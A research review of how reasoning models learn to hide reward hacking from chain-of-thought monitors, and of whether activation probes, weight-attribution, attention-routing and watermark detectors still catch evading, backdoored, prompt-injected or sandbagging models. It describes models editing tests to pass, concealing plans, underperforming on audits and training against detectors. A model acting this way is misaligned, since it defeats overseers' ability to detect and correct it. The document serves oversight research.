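Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as code that passes its tests, and models often find ways to get the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models that reason in writing frequently state their plan to cheat first, so a developer may want to penalise reasoning that contains such plans. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gave the first experimental demonstration that this penalty can make cheating harder to detect from the reasoning. The penalised model cheated less, but its reasoning revealed almost none of the cheating that remained.

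### Cheating with clean-looking reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor while the model still cheats openly. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model during its training. Two cheats had spread to nearly every programming task. A simple text search could find both in hindsight, so the researchers knew which attempts contained them.

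| Cheat | Recall, actions only | Recall, actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program before all the tests ran | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests by raising an exception | 80% | 97% |
| Both cheats | 60% | 95% |

The researchers then trained a less advanced model against a monitor that read only its reasoning. The model had to repair code until all the tests passed, and it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This measure doesn't depend on any monitor, as a fair test of evasion requires.

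The monitor's recall was close to 100% without the pressure and nearly zero with it. The pressured model cheated less, but most of the misbehaviour continued, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a post about the same experiment. Baker and colleagues plot the cheating rates without giving exact figures.

Early in training, pressure from the monitor seemed to help. The model solved more tasks honestly than the one trained without that pressure, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that got past the monitor became much more common. The researchers also let each model retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. By the middle of training, the model that cheated openly often used up all its attempts, while the model that concealed its cheating could always get one accepted, so a developer who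 only counted flags would have chosen the concealing model.

Concealment did not visibly hurt performance in this experiment. The pressured model solved more tasks honestly than the unpressured one throughout training. An obfuscation tax is still possible, because the pressure also discouraged some cheating, which alone would leave more attempts for honest work. The cheating was also easy, and Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheats to be harder to hide.

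In OpenAI's published example, the chain of thought contains little evidence of the cheat. The model discusses several possible causes of a bug and mentions only in its last few words that it could adapt the test instead. It then edits the test to check nothing. Anyone who saw the edit could easily have spotted the cheat, and Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheats went undetected only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions.

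A monitor can also put pressure on a model without being part of the reward. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its monitor found in its training tasks, but any that the monitor missed remained. Baker and colleagues worry that this could gradually favour hidden cheating, though they had found no evidence of it. Pressure on the reasoning does not always lead to concealment. The forum post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier results as inconsistent, since the reasoning stayed readable in some experiments.

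### What the probes still found

Outside researchers could not examine the internals of OpenAI's models. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reproduced the concealment in open models and trained linear probes on their activations at the reasoning tokens. The probes' recall stayed high after the models had learned to fool the text monitor. The models were therefore still computing something related to the cheating while they wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

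The paper tests linear probes on a model that evades a chain-of-thought monitor. Its abstract suggests that a second detector can still work on such a model. But the abstract gives no detection rates for the probes or the monitor, so it doesn't support collateral sensitivity, in which evading one detector makes a model easier for another to catch.

The paper uses two environments with a planted opportunity to cheat. One is MBPP, a collection of short programming problems that a model can also solve honestly. The other is Largest Island, where only cheating earns a reward. This difference affects how to interpret high recall. If a model cheats in 95 of 100 attempts, a probe that flags every attempt has 100% recall and is right 95% of the time, even though it can't tell cheating from honest attempts. In Largest Island, a probe might also learn to recognise attempts that will succeed, because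 only cheating succeeds there. MBPP is the better test because it lets us compare honest and dishonest solutions to the same problem.

The paper also found that activations during the reasoning and during the answer differ more when the model cheats. This may be because the reasoning describes an honest repair while the answer does something else. A developer could look for this possible signature without knowing which cheat to expect. But the abstract links the separation to cheating, not to concealment. If models that cheat openly also show it, it would be a sign of reward hacking in general. Activations will also differ between English reasoning and a code answer in any model, so a developer would need to know how large the gap normally is.

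### Before or after concealment

How impressive the probes' recall is depends on when the researchers trained them, and the abstract leaves this open.

A probe trained before the model learns to conceal its cheating would be more practical. While the model still cheats openly, the text monitor catches nearly all of it, so the developer could use the monitor's verdicts as training labels. If the probe still worked later, when the model's reasoning no longer revealed the cheating, the developer would have a detector that needed no examples of concealment.

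However, such a probe could fail simply because the model's activations drift during reinforcement learning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this drift occurs whether or not a probe is part of the reward, and that it can be enough to stop a deception detector from firing. The risk grows the longer the model is trained between fitting the probe and using it.

A probe trained after the model has learned to conceal its cheating avoids the drift, but its success would be less surprising, given the similar result from Lyons Keenan and colleagues. It also needs labelled examples of hidden cheating. In programming, the developer can get these labels by running tests that the model hasn't seen. But the probe is most useful for tasks without such tests, such as writing a report, so it has to work in environments it wasn't trained on.

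Training on one of the two environments and testing on the other would be a first check of this, but the abstract doesn't mention doing so. The test would be demanding, because the cheats in the two environments probably look quite different. It matters because models that learn to conceal their reasoning on some tasks can also conceal it on tasks where they had no such training, according to evidence cited by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues.

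### Whether the plan is still in the text

A probe that beats a text monitor has usually had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the behaviour. The monitor is typically a general-purpose language model given an instruction and perhaps a few examples, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is no longer in the text.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with a GPT-5.2 monitor on nine tasks where the monitor did poorly on cases unlike its examples. Probes often did better than the monitor, and so did a simple classifier that counts words and has no access to activations. If the word counter matched the probe on a model that conceals its cheating, that would show the cheating is still detectable from the model's wording, even though a language model reading for meaning misses it.

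A different control is to give the concealing model's reasoning to a model that never learned to cheat. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) did something similar with several kinds of reward hacking. In a task where the flawed reward favoured long answers, one set of models said so openly in their reasoning, while another set only listed many topics to cover. The model that had not learned to cheat exploited the reward about equally often when given either kind of reasoning. The list of topics therefore caused the exploitation, even though a monitor could read it without detecting the aim.

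A monitor may also fail because the reasoning is garbled or coded, but probes can have an advantage even when it is neither. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) looked through thousands of reasoning samples from models that had not been trained to conceal anything and found coherent English throughout. Their GPT-4.1-nano monitor still predicted unsafe answers no better than harmful-content classifiers did. It apparently relied on how harmful the reasoning looked, which is a poor guide to whether the answer will be safe.

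*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a 7-billion-parameter model and reports figures for both types of detector. Each detector predicted from part of the reasoning whether the final answer to a harmful request would be unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of safe answers and the share of unsafe answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

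| Set of requests | GPT-4.1-nano, reading text | Qwen3.5, reading text | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe leads by 4 to 11 points, a useful margin, but its accuracy is modest and this model was not concealing anything. A much larger gap on a model that was concealing something would suggest that concealment removes information from the text but leaves it in the activations.

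### Making concealed reasoning readable again

Anwar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether further training could reverse the damage. Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's own answer. For one prompt, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each with an answer. The score for an answer o of m tokens that followed the reasoning z is:

score = (1/m) × ln [p(o | z) / average of p(o | z′)]

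Here p(o | z) is the probability that the model gives answer o after reasoning z, and the average runs over all the reasoning sampled for that prompt, including z. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three samples. The average is 0.3 and the score is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer has a probability of 0.3 after each of the four, the score is 0.

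The training concentrates on the less informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, since the model could otherwise raise its score by inventing a private code. The method uses no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

The researchers tried it on two concealing models. One, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, denied product defects to customers and had learned from documents to keep this out of its reasoning, without direct pressure from a monitor. It reproduces a model by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), in whose experiment undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. Across their eight models, those with more control over their reasoning concealed more successfully, with a correlation of 0.80. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. The other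 concealing model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had learned to cheat on MBPP under pressure from a monitor, so it more closely matches the models in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*.

The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others. They are approximate, because the results after training are averages over several runs.

| Model | Deceptive or cheating answers | Monitor's recall on them | Caught, per 100 answers | Missed, per 100 answers |
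|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, concealing | 55.6% | 39.5% | 22 | 34 |
| Customer support, after training | 24.5% | 93.1% | 23 | 2 |
| Programming, concealing | 86.3% | 1.4% | 1 | 85 |
| Programming, after training | 26.6% | 37.4% | 10 | 17 |

For the customer-support model, recall rose to 93.1% and the hidden lies nearly disappeared. The monitor was then wrong about only 1.6% of all answers, so the higher recall can't have come with many false alarms. Readability recovered much less in the programming model, where the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the cheating.

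The better of the two results is hard to interpret because recall counts only the answers that remain deceptive. The monitor caught about 22 lies per 100 answers before the training and 23 after it. The training could have produced these numbers by turning hidden lies into honest disclosures and leaving the open lies as they were, without making any lie easier to read. Anwar and colleagues consider the higher recall consistent with the model revealing more. Following individual scenarios through the training would show whether it did. The programming model offers better evidence. The monitor caught about one cheat per 100 answers before the training and ten after it, so some cheating must have become more visible.

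### What the recovery cost

The programming model's share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The earlier figure was low because the model was cheating, so it shouldn't be read as an obfuscation tax. When the researchers combined one version's reasoning with the other version's code writing, they found that the concealing model could already write correct code if it started from suitable reasoning.

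However, the share of attempts that were either correct solutions or cheats fell from 97.5% to about 75%. The remaining quarter presumably failed the visible tests, which the model had learned to pass by any means, so a developer who looked only at those tests would conclude that the model had become worse.

Training without the penalty for changing what follows from the reasoning gave a poorer result. The monitor's recall on cheating rose to 54.5%, but it also flagged 20.1% of honest attempts, and only about 21% of solutions were correct, with large differences between runs. In customer support, however, training without the penalty removed the deception completely. The penalty is therefore a safeguard, but it may also prevent good changes.

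The stable performance that Anwar and colleagues report on MMLU-Pro and AIME is for a third model, whose reasoning had become harder to follow when they shortened it. They also found no meaningful increase in that model's control over its own reasoning beyond the effect of length. They do not establish whether the recovered readability would last under renewed pressure from a monitor.

The training also improved the probe, raising every balanced accuracy figure in the table by 3 to 11 points on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Developers who want readable reasoning therefore don't seem to have to give up readable activations.

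### The developer's bill and the evader's

OpenAI uses the similar-sounding term "monitorability tax" for a cost that falls on someone else:

| | Obfuscation tax | Monitorability tax |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A model that evades a monitor | A developer who wants to keep reasoning readable |
| What it costs | Quality of work while evading | Computing time, money or some capability |
| Example | More wrong database queries | A smaller model that reasons for longer |

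Developers benefit from a high obfuscation tax, because it makes evasion less useful or easier to notice, and from a low monitorability tax, because a high one tempts them to give up on readable reasoning.

Baker and colleagues describe the monitorability tax as a loss that developers may have to accept. In their experiment, the model trained under pressure on its reasoning showed no measurable loss from evading the monitor and solved more tasks honestly. A developer who follows OpenAI's advice to avoid such strong pressure would give up that gain.

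*Monitoring Monitorability* describes the monitorability tax as the extra computing needed for longer reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing power to pretrain some as others, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model's reasoning was often easier to monitor. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), also uses the term for a slight loss of capability with the same amount of computing. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each size of model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

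Some monitoring can wait until there is a reason for suspicion. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and monitored the resulting reasoning. Detection generally improved, but it improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up and not its reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and a model that has learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning might do the same in the follow-up.

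Anwar and colleagues' experiment with shortened reasoning roughly measures how many extra tokens readability requires. Shortening the reasoning saved tokens, but a grader found that it left out more of what led to the answer. On the GPQA science questions, their training recovered 56% of the lost readability while keeping 80% of the token savings. The trade-off was much worse on the AIME mathematics problems, where the training recovered only 24% of the lost readability and kept 73% of the savings.

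### Pressure from both detectors at once

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* recommends monitoring activations as a more robust alternative to monitoring written reasoning. However, its models were trained against only a chain-of-thought monitor, so training put no pressure on them to evade the probes. Searches found no published experiment that trained a model against a chain-of-thought monitor and an activation probe at the same time.

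The most closely related results are mixed. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a model against a probe and a detector of unusual activations, it evaded both with no sign of difficulty. But when Anthropic put a model under pressure from one monitor of its reasoning and another of its code, reasoning no longer helped the model cheat unnoticed. A text monitor and a probe constrain less similar things than two activation detectors do, which might make it harder to satisfy both. The constraints still overlap, because the words a model writes affect its later activations.

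*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a forum post, gives a reason for moderate optimism. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a probe's penalty makes attempts that trigger the probe less likely, but it doesn't directly train the model to write the same text with different activations. The post adds that this is no guarantee, because models learn to fool text monitors under equally indirect pressure. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that a model can fool a probe by writing a justification for the cheat. A convincing justification might also satisfy a text monitor.

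To find out, researchers would need four versions of one model: one trained without either detector, one against each detector alone, and one against both. Hidden tests would measure how often each version cheats and how many tasks it solves honestly. A probe not used in training, set to flag 1% of honest attempts, would then show whether the version trained against both detectors still carries readable signs of cheating. The tasks should include some where cheating requires planning.

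## Detectors that measure something different

Probes could still find cheating that a text monitor missed, so evading one detector may not evade another that uses a different kind of evidence. Evasion does often work across detectors of the same kind, as with the Mahalanobis detectors in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. Four studies from 2026 tested pairs of less similar detectors.

### Rises, falls and hidden baselines

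When something evades one detector, a second detector's recall can rise, stay the same or fall, and only a rise is collateral sensitivity. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to know what the second detector caught beforehand. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a text classifier missed 12 of 40 prompts in their original wording. After the prompts were tuned to get past a different classifier, it missed the same 12 and two more. Counting all 14 misses as cross-resistance would overstate the effect of the tuning.

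A badly set threshold can be just as misleading. One detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* seemed to withstand adaptive attacks because it flagged all of them, but it also flagged 77% of harmless images it hadn't seen before.

Even a real rise may not last. It is more likely to last if the model can't keep up the behaviour without producing what the detector measures than if the evader simply doesn't know the detector or has never had to adapt to it. Optimising an evader against the deployed detector can show which is the case. The unusual-activation detector failed once researchers included it in training, which showed that the model could keep up the behaviour without triggering it. That may not be possible when detection uses restricted prompts.

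### A text classifier beside an activation probe

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection in a model acting as a customer-service agent. The attacks told the model to abandon that role, and sometimes it did.

The researchers first looked for the layer where a probe would be most useful. They took runs in which the 36-layer model obeyed, replaced its activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted, and checked whether it now resisted. The swap rarely made the model resist when done in the first half of the network, but it did so about 90% of the time at layer 24.

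A linear probe was trained at layer 24 on 128 principal components of the 2,560 activations. In a test with 100 harmless questions that deliberately used the vocabulary of attacks, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.888 for a similar probe at layer 1. The layer 1 probe seems to have relied on spelling, since it caught only 13% of attacks that replaced letters with similar-looking digits, while the layer 24 probe caught them all.

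The second detector was an off-the-shelf classifier that reads only the text of the prompt. It had an AUROC of 0.709 on the same test. Wen and colleagues then optimised inputs against the probe at layer 24, with full access to it, while keeping the model obedient to the injected instructions. These are the recalls at a 5% false positive rate, which is looser than the 1% in most of the earlier comparisons:

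| Detector | Ordinary attacks | Attacks that evade the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 24 | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

The text classifier's recall barely changed. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 40 inputs, and if so, the classifier missed one more input than before.

A developer who used both detectors would catch between 60% and 100% of the evading inputs, depending on how much their misses overlap. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 79%. Using both would also flag up to 10% of harmless inputs.

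The evader had adapted to the probe but not to the text classifier, so the result is not evidence of a constraint. The classifier also offers little secrecy, because anyone can obtain an off-the-shelf one and practise on it. Wen and colleagues regard the probe as a complementary signal, not a standalone defence.

### Which weights a response depends on

The group that studied a model learning from a monitor's verdicts also developed a detector that compares how responses depend on the model's weights, rather than measuring activations (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*).

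A developer collects trusted responses, which she believes the model produced in its normal way. She then makes many small, partly random changes to the weights. After each change, she measures the loss on each response, which is how improbable the response is under the altered model. If two responses rely on the same parts of the model, the same changes will tend to disturb both, and their losses will rise and fall together.

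An invented example with four changes shows the calculation:

| Change to the weights | Loss, trusted response | Loss, ordinary new response | Loss, suspicious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with the trusted response | – | 1 | 0 |

The detector's score for a response x is its average correlation with all the trusted responses z:

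score(x) = average over z of correlation(loss of z, loss of x)

A low score means that the trusted responses don't account for how the model produced x, which isn't necessarily harmful. In one test, a model judged whether sums were correct while playing either of two characters, one of whom always got the first digit wrong. The method separated the two characters perfectly, although both answered only "True" or "False". It detects only that the model worked differently, so a developer would still have to find out what the difference is.

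The main test on language models used backdoors. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave a fixed hostile reply when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Keenan and colleagues trained one version to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector while keeping this behaviour. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on that version and on a model with an ordinary backdoor:

| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to look normal |
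|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++, a variant | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The other detectors that read activations all got worse, although the training had targeted only the first. The autoencoder fell below 0.5, so it usually rated the hostile replies as more normal than harmless ones. TED had improved on an evading model in Bailey and colleagues' experiment but didn't here, perhaps because they had trained their model against several detectors instead of one.

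Functional attribution kept working almost perfectly. With about 313 responses of each kind, an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 implies a recall of at least 95% at 1% false positives. But the detector's score was already at the maximum on the ordinary backdoor, so the test couldn't have shown an increase. A version of the detector that made far fewer changes to the weights would be less accurate, which would leave more room for the score to rise.

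The evader had never adapted to functional attribution, so whether the protection would survive such adaptation is unknown. It might, because a backdoor has to leave ordinary responses intact, so training will tend to put it in combinations of weights that ordinary responses hardly depend on. The detector measures this separation. Keenan and colleagues tested the idea in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For ordinary images, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to change, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger.

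However, the margin was narrow. Their theory predicts detection when a quantity exceeds 1, and in this small network it was 1.15. An evader might also learn a backdoor that shares more weights with ordinary responses. Training an evader against functional attribution would show whether it could learn such a backdoor and still behave normally without the trigger.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per response on a powerful graphics processor, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the detectors that read activations. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the responses it flags.

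Against evasion, that arrangement would give up most of the benefit. Suppose the Mahalanobis detector, which has an AUROC of 0.660 on the evading model, comes first, and the scores of harmless and hostile responses follow bell curves of equal width. If it sends 5% of harmless responses to the next stage, it will send only about 14% of hostile ones. To send 95% of hostile responses, it would have to send about 86% of harmless ones.

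### Where later tokens get their information

A language model moves information between tokens mainly through attention. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) uses these weights to examine models with a backdoor that makes them ignore any passage between two markers. Such a model could review code and miss a security flaw planted between the markers.

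The first detector was a probe that tried to identify the passage's contents from the activations where the answer begins. Guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. On a model that had learned only to ignore the passage, the probe succeeded 57% of the time, even while the model denied that the passage existed.

The second detector measures how much later tokens attend to the passage, compared with an equally long stretch of text just before it:

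routing ratio = attention to the passage / attention to the stretch before it

Russinovich averages this ratio over the layers. In the original 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 it was 1.97, so later tokens attended about twice as much to the passage as to the text before it. He then trained six models that ignored the passage and also evaded the probe:

| Model | Probe accuracy, evading model | Routing ratio, original model | Routing ratio, evading model |
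|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.7% | 1.97 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 2.6% | 1.59 | 0.00024 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 2.2% | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, 32 billion | 2.8% | 0.76 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 80 billion | 4.5% | 1.63 | 0.00020 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 2.7% | 1.69 | 0.43 |

The probe performed close to chance on all six models, and their ratios were all well below those of the original models. Benchmark scores would not have distinguished these models from the originals. In five of the six, no score fell by more than 1.6 points.

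These comparisons alone don't establish collateral sensitivity, because the evading models also ignore the passage and the original models don't. That difference might explain the low ratio, but two other results suggest that the evasion does. A version of the small Gemma model that went through the same training, without the part that hides the passage from probes, had a ratio of 1.90, almost the same as the original's, and the probe read the passage perfectly. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model that mostly ignored the passage but didn't evade the probe had a ratio of 1.01, within the range of the original models. The version of this larger model that evaded the probe had a ratio of 0.17.

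So the routing detector became more sensitive, and the same part of the training that defeated the probe made the routing abnormal. This is the best evidence of collateral sensitivity in the four studies, but it doesn't include recall at a 1% false positive rate, and the normal range comes from only six original models.

### Three evaders that adapted

The six evading models had not adapted to the routing ratio. Russinovich also tried three evaders on the small Gemma model that adapted in different ways. In the last column, a working backdoor would score close to zero:

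| Evader adapted to | Probe accuracy | Routing ratio | Answers that revealed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 30% | 0.03–0.08 | Over 90%, on a separate measure |
| Total attention to the passage | 99.8% | 7.31 | 100% |
| The routing ratio itself | 100% | 1.20 | 97% |

The model with the ratio of 7.31 wasn't hiding anything, since it used the passage as freely as the original model did and the probe could read it. The ratio looks like a large rise in sensitivity, but it would be a candidate for collateral sensitivity only if taken alone.

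The ratio was high because this evader adapted to the wrong quantity. It matched the normal amount of attention to the passage, which is only the numerator, but the denominator changed. If 2% of the attention goes to the passage and 1% to the text before it, the ratio is 2. If the second share drops to 0.25%, the ratio rises to 8, although attention to the passage hasn't changed.

The most informative evader, which adapted to the deployed ratio, achieved normal routing but stopped ignoring the passage. The same attempt on the small Qwen model partly succeeded. Its ratio was normal at 1.04, and it revealed the passage in only 71% of answers, so some of the backdoor survived. However, the probe could still read the passage 99.6% of the time. No evader kept the behaviour, evaded the probe and restored normal routing at the same time.

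This is some evidence of a real constraint, and there is a plausible reason for one. The simplest way for a model to keep information about the passage out of later activations is to attend to the passage less. But attention weights determine only how much one token takes from another, while a separate calculation determines what it takes. A model could in principle attend to the passage normally and take in nothing informative. Russinovich doesn't claim that the trade-off is fundamental, and three evaders on small models are too few to show whether it is.

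The detector also requires an auditor to know or suspect what the markers are. When Russinovich screened 192 candidate pairs, the true markers ranked first for every backdoored model he tested, but searches that started without a list never found them. An auditor who knows the markers could instead put facts between them and ask the model about each one. In a test with eight facts, original models recovered all eight and a backdoored one recovered none.

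### A direction chosen by a secret key

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to rely on secrecy. The company running the model uses a secret key to pick a random direction in activation space, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along this direction during harmful responses and the opposite way during harmless ones.

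To check a response, the company measures the cosine similarity cₜ between the direction and the activations at each of the n tokens. Later tokens count for more, because harmful content tends to become more explicit as a response goes on:

score = Σₜ (t/n) × cₜ / Σₜ (t/n)

For four tokens with similarities of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, this gives 0.22, while a plain average would give 0.15.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. An input that keeps activations away from one direction may therefore have no effect on activations along the other. The researchers tested this with attackers who knew the whole method and could build their own detectors, but didn't have the company's key.

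The table gives recall at 1% false positives on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, calculated from the share of harmful responses that each detector missed. For the other detectors, the attackers practised on a similar guard or on a probe they had trained themselves:

| Deployed detector | Attackers used no detector | Attackers practised on their own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, reads text | 10% | 15% |
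| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 12% | 21% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 25% | 7% |
| Watermark with a different key | 32% | 63% |

The ordinary probe weakened. Probes trained on similar data find much the same direction, so practice at evading one also helps evade another. The watermark's recall nearly doubled, which would make it a second case of collateral sensitivity.

Aremu and colleagues attribute the result to the independence of the keys. That would explain why practice didn't help the attackers, but not why recall rose from about 32% to 63%. The two text guards also caught more of the practised inputs, even though the attackers had practised on a guard much like them. Perhaps these inputs were just easier to detect. To check, the researchers could collect similar inputs that get harmful answers, chosen without regard to any key, and compare recall on the two sets.

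Practising on more keys didn't help much either. Of 1,000 candidate inputs, only 16 got past four detectors with different keys, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth detector. That is about the same rate as after practice on one key, though 16 inputs are too few to measure it well. The researchers suspect that some harmful responses produce a weak signal with any key.

The protection depends on the key. None of the attackers could query the deployed detector, and the researchers make no claim about attackers who can. In the same experiment, a detector with the key the attackers had practised on caught none of the inputs. This result was guaranteed, because the researchers had kept only inputs that evaded that detector, but it shows that attackers can find such inputs.

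This kind of protection can still be worth having, since a company can replace a leaked key. Fine-tuning this model with a new key takes about four hours on a single graphics processor. The protection also reduces capability slightly, with average losses of up to 2.2 points on seven benchmarks.

In these tests the evader was a user who saw only the model's text. A developer who used the watermark's verdicts to train the model could teach it to avoid the secret direction even if no one revealed that direction, because the verdicts depend on the key. A company that wants to keep this protection would have to keep the verdicts out of training.

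## Telling evasion from ordinary fine-tuning

All fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a detector that separates an evading model from its original may be detecting only the extra training. This is the main reason to doubt any claimed signature of evasion.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, measured how easy fine-tuning alone is to detect. The study fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, which had 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, on different random subsets of data. The copies didn't differ in honesty or any other behaviour under study, but probes told them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. A near-perfect score between two individual models is therefore weak evidence of evasion, because two harmless models can produce it too.

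The size of the change in activations isn't enough to tell evasion from ordinary fine-tuning either. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tried to use it to detect hidden behaviour in models whose safety training had included poisoned data. The safety training and the poisoning both changed the activations noticeably, so size alone couldn't separate them.

### A perfect probe that flagged harmless models

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed how badly this can mislead a developer. The paper studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Its main model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, could solve about half of a set of school mathematics problems but failed nearly all of them when the prompt announced an audit.

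One detector compared the text of the model's answers with and without the announcement, using features such as length and hedging. This detector's AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.560 after the researchers adapted the model to it, but the announcement still lowered the model's accuracy by 40 to 49 points.

An activation probe seemed to be a much better detector. The researchers trained it to separate the first sandbagging version from the original model and didn't update it afterwards. On three new samples of 200 questions, it perfectly separated the original model from the version that evaded the text detector. The probe therefore seems to still work after a model has evaded the text detector.

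The probe had learned to recognise fine-tuned models. When the researchers ran it on two harmless fine-tunes, it flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of their examples. It also gave eight other fine-tuned models average probabilities of at least 0.979, though they turned out not to sandbag under the prompt used for testing.

### Attempts to repair the probe

A natural repair is to train the probe against a harmless fine-tune instead of the original model. Soopal and colleagues made three kinds:

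| Harmless model | How it compares with the sandbagging model |
|---|---|
| Same prompts | Trained on the same prompts, but with every answer correct |
| Second mix | Trained on a different mix of harmless data |
| Changed format | Reacts to the audit announcement by changing the format of its answers, with at most a 3-point change in accuracy |

They first trained a probe to tell a sandbagging model from a same-prompts model. They also trained probes on several such pairs from separate training runs. A probe flagged an example if it gave sandbagging a probability of at least 0.5.

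| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | The same pair, new questions | 1.000 | 0–1.5% |
| One pair | The same sandbagging model and a second-mix model | 1.000 | 25.5% |
| One pair | Three pairs from new training runs | 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 | – |
| Four pairs | A fifth pair, with each pair held out in turn | 0.762–1.000 | 0–65.5% |

The repair worked perfectly on the pair of models it was made for but failed on new pairs. In two of the new pairs, the probe usually gave the harmless model higher scores than the sandbagging one. Zolfaghari's result suggests this happened because any two training runs leave different traces, so a probe trained on one pair can succeed by learning traces that have nothing to do with sandbagging.

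The 25.5% in the second row has a milder explanation. The probe still ranked the examples correctly (AUROC 1.000), so a higher threshold would have removed the false alarms. But to find that threshold, a developer would need a harmless model trained in a similar way, and she may not know how the model she is testing was trained.

Before testing, the researchers decided to count a probe as transferring to new training runs only if it had an AUROC of at least 0.9 and a false positive rate of at most 10% in at least four of five held-out runs. The probe trained against same-prompts models met both conditions in one of the five runs. Adding the other two kinds of harmless model to its training raised this to two runs.

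Probes did even worse on kinds of harmless model that were missing from their training data. A probe trained without changed-format models passed in only one of five runs, and its false positive rate reached 89.5%. It may have learned to detect any reaction to the audit announcement, including a harmless one.

The rule was slightly unfair, because one of the five supposed sandbagging models lost only 4 points of accuracy when the prompt announced an audit. A good probe shouldn't have flagged that model, and the other probes trained on its examples, which were wrongly labelled as sandbagging. Even without that model, the better probe passed in at most two of the remaining four. The 10% limit was also lenient, since much of the research on evasion uses 1%. The study's main weakness is that its probe transfer tests all used one small model and one kind of sandbagging.

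A single training run can also give a poor estimate of an obfuscation tax. Without the audit announcement, the first model that evaded the text detector solved 42.5% of the problems, about 11 points less than the two earlier versions, which solved 53% and 54%. When the researchers repeated the training, the working models solved 47–53%. Part of this difference may come from a longer limit on answers in the later tests.

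### Message-hiding models without a harmless control

Westphal and colleagues studied message-hiding models in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (January 2026). They also trained probes to read the individual bits of each hidden message. At the last layer, the probes were right 95–100% of the time on most fine-tuned models, but about 60% of the time on the base models.

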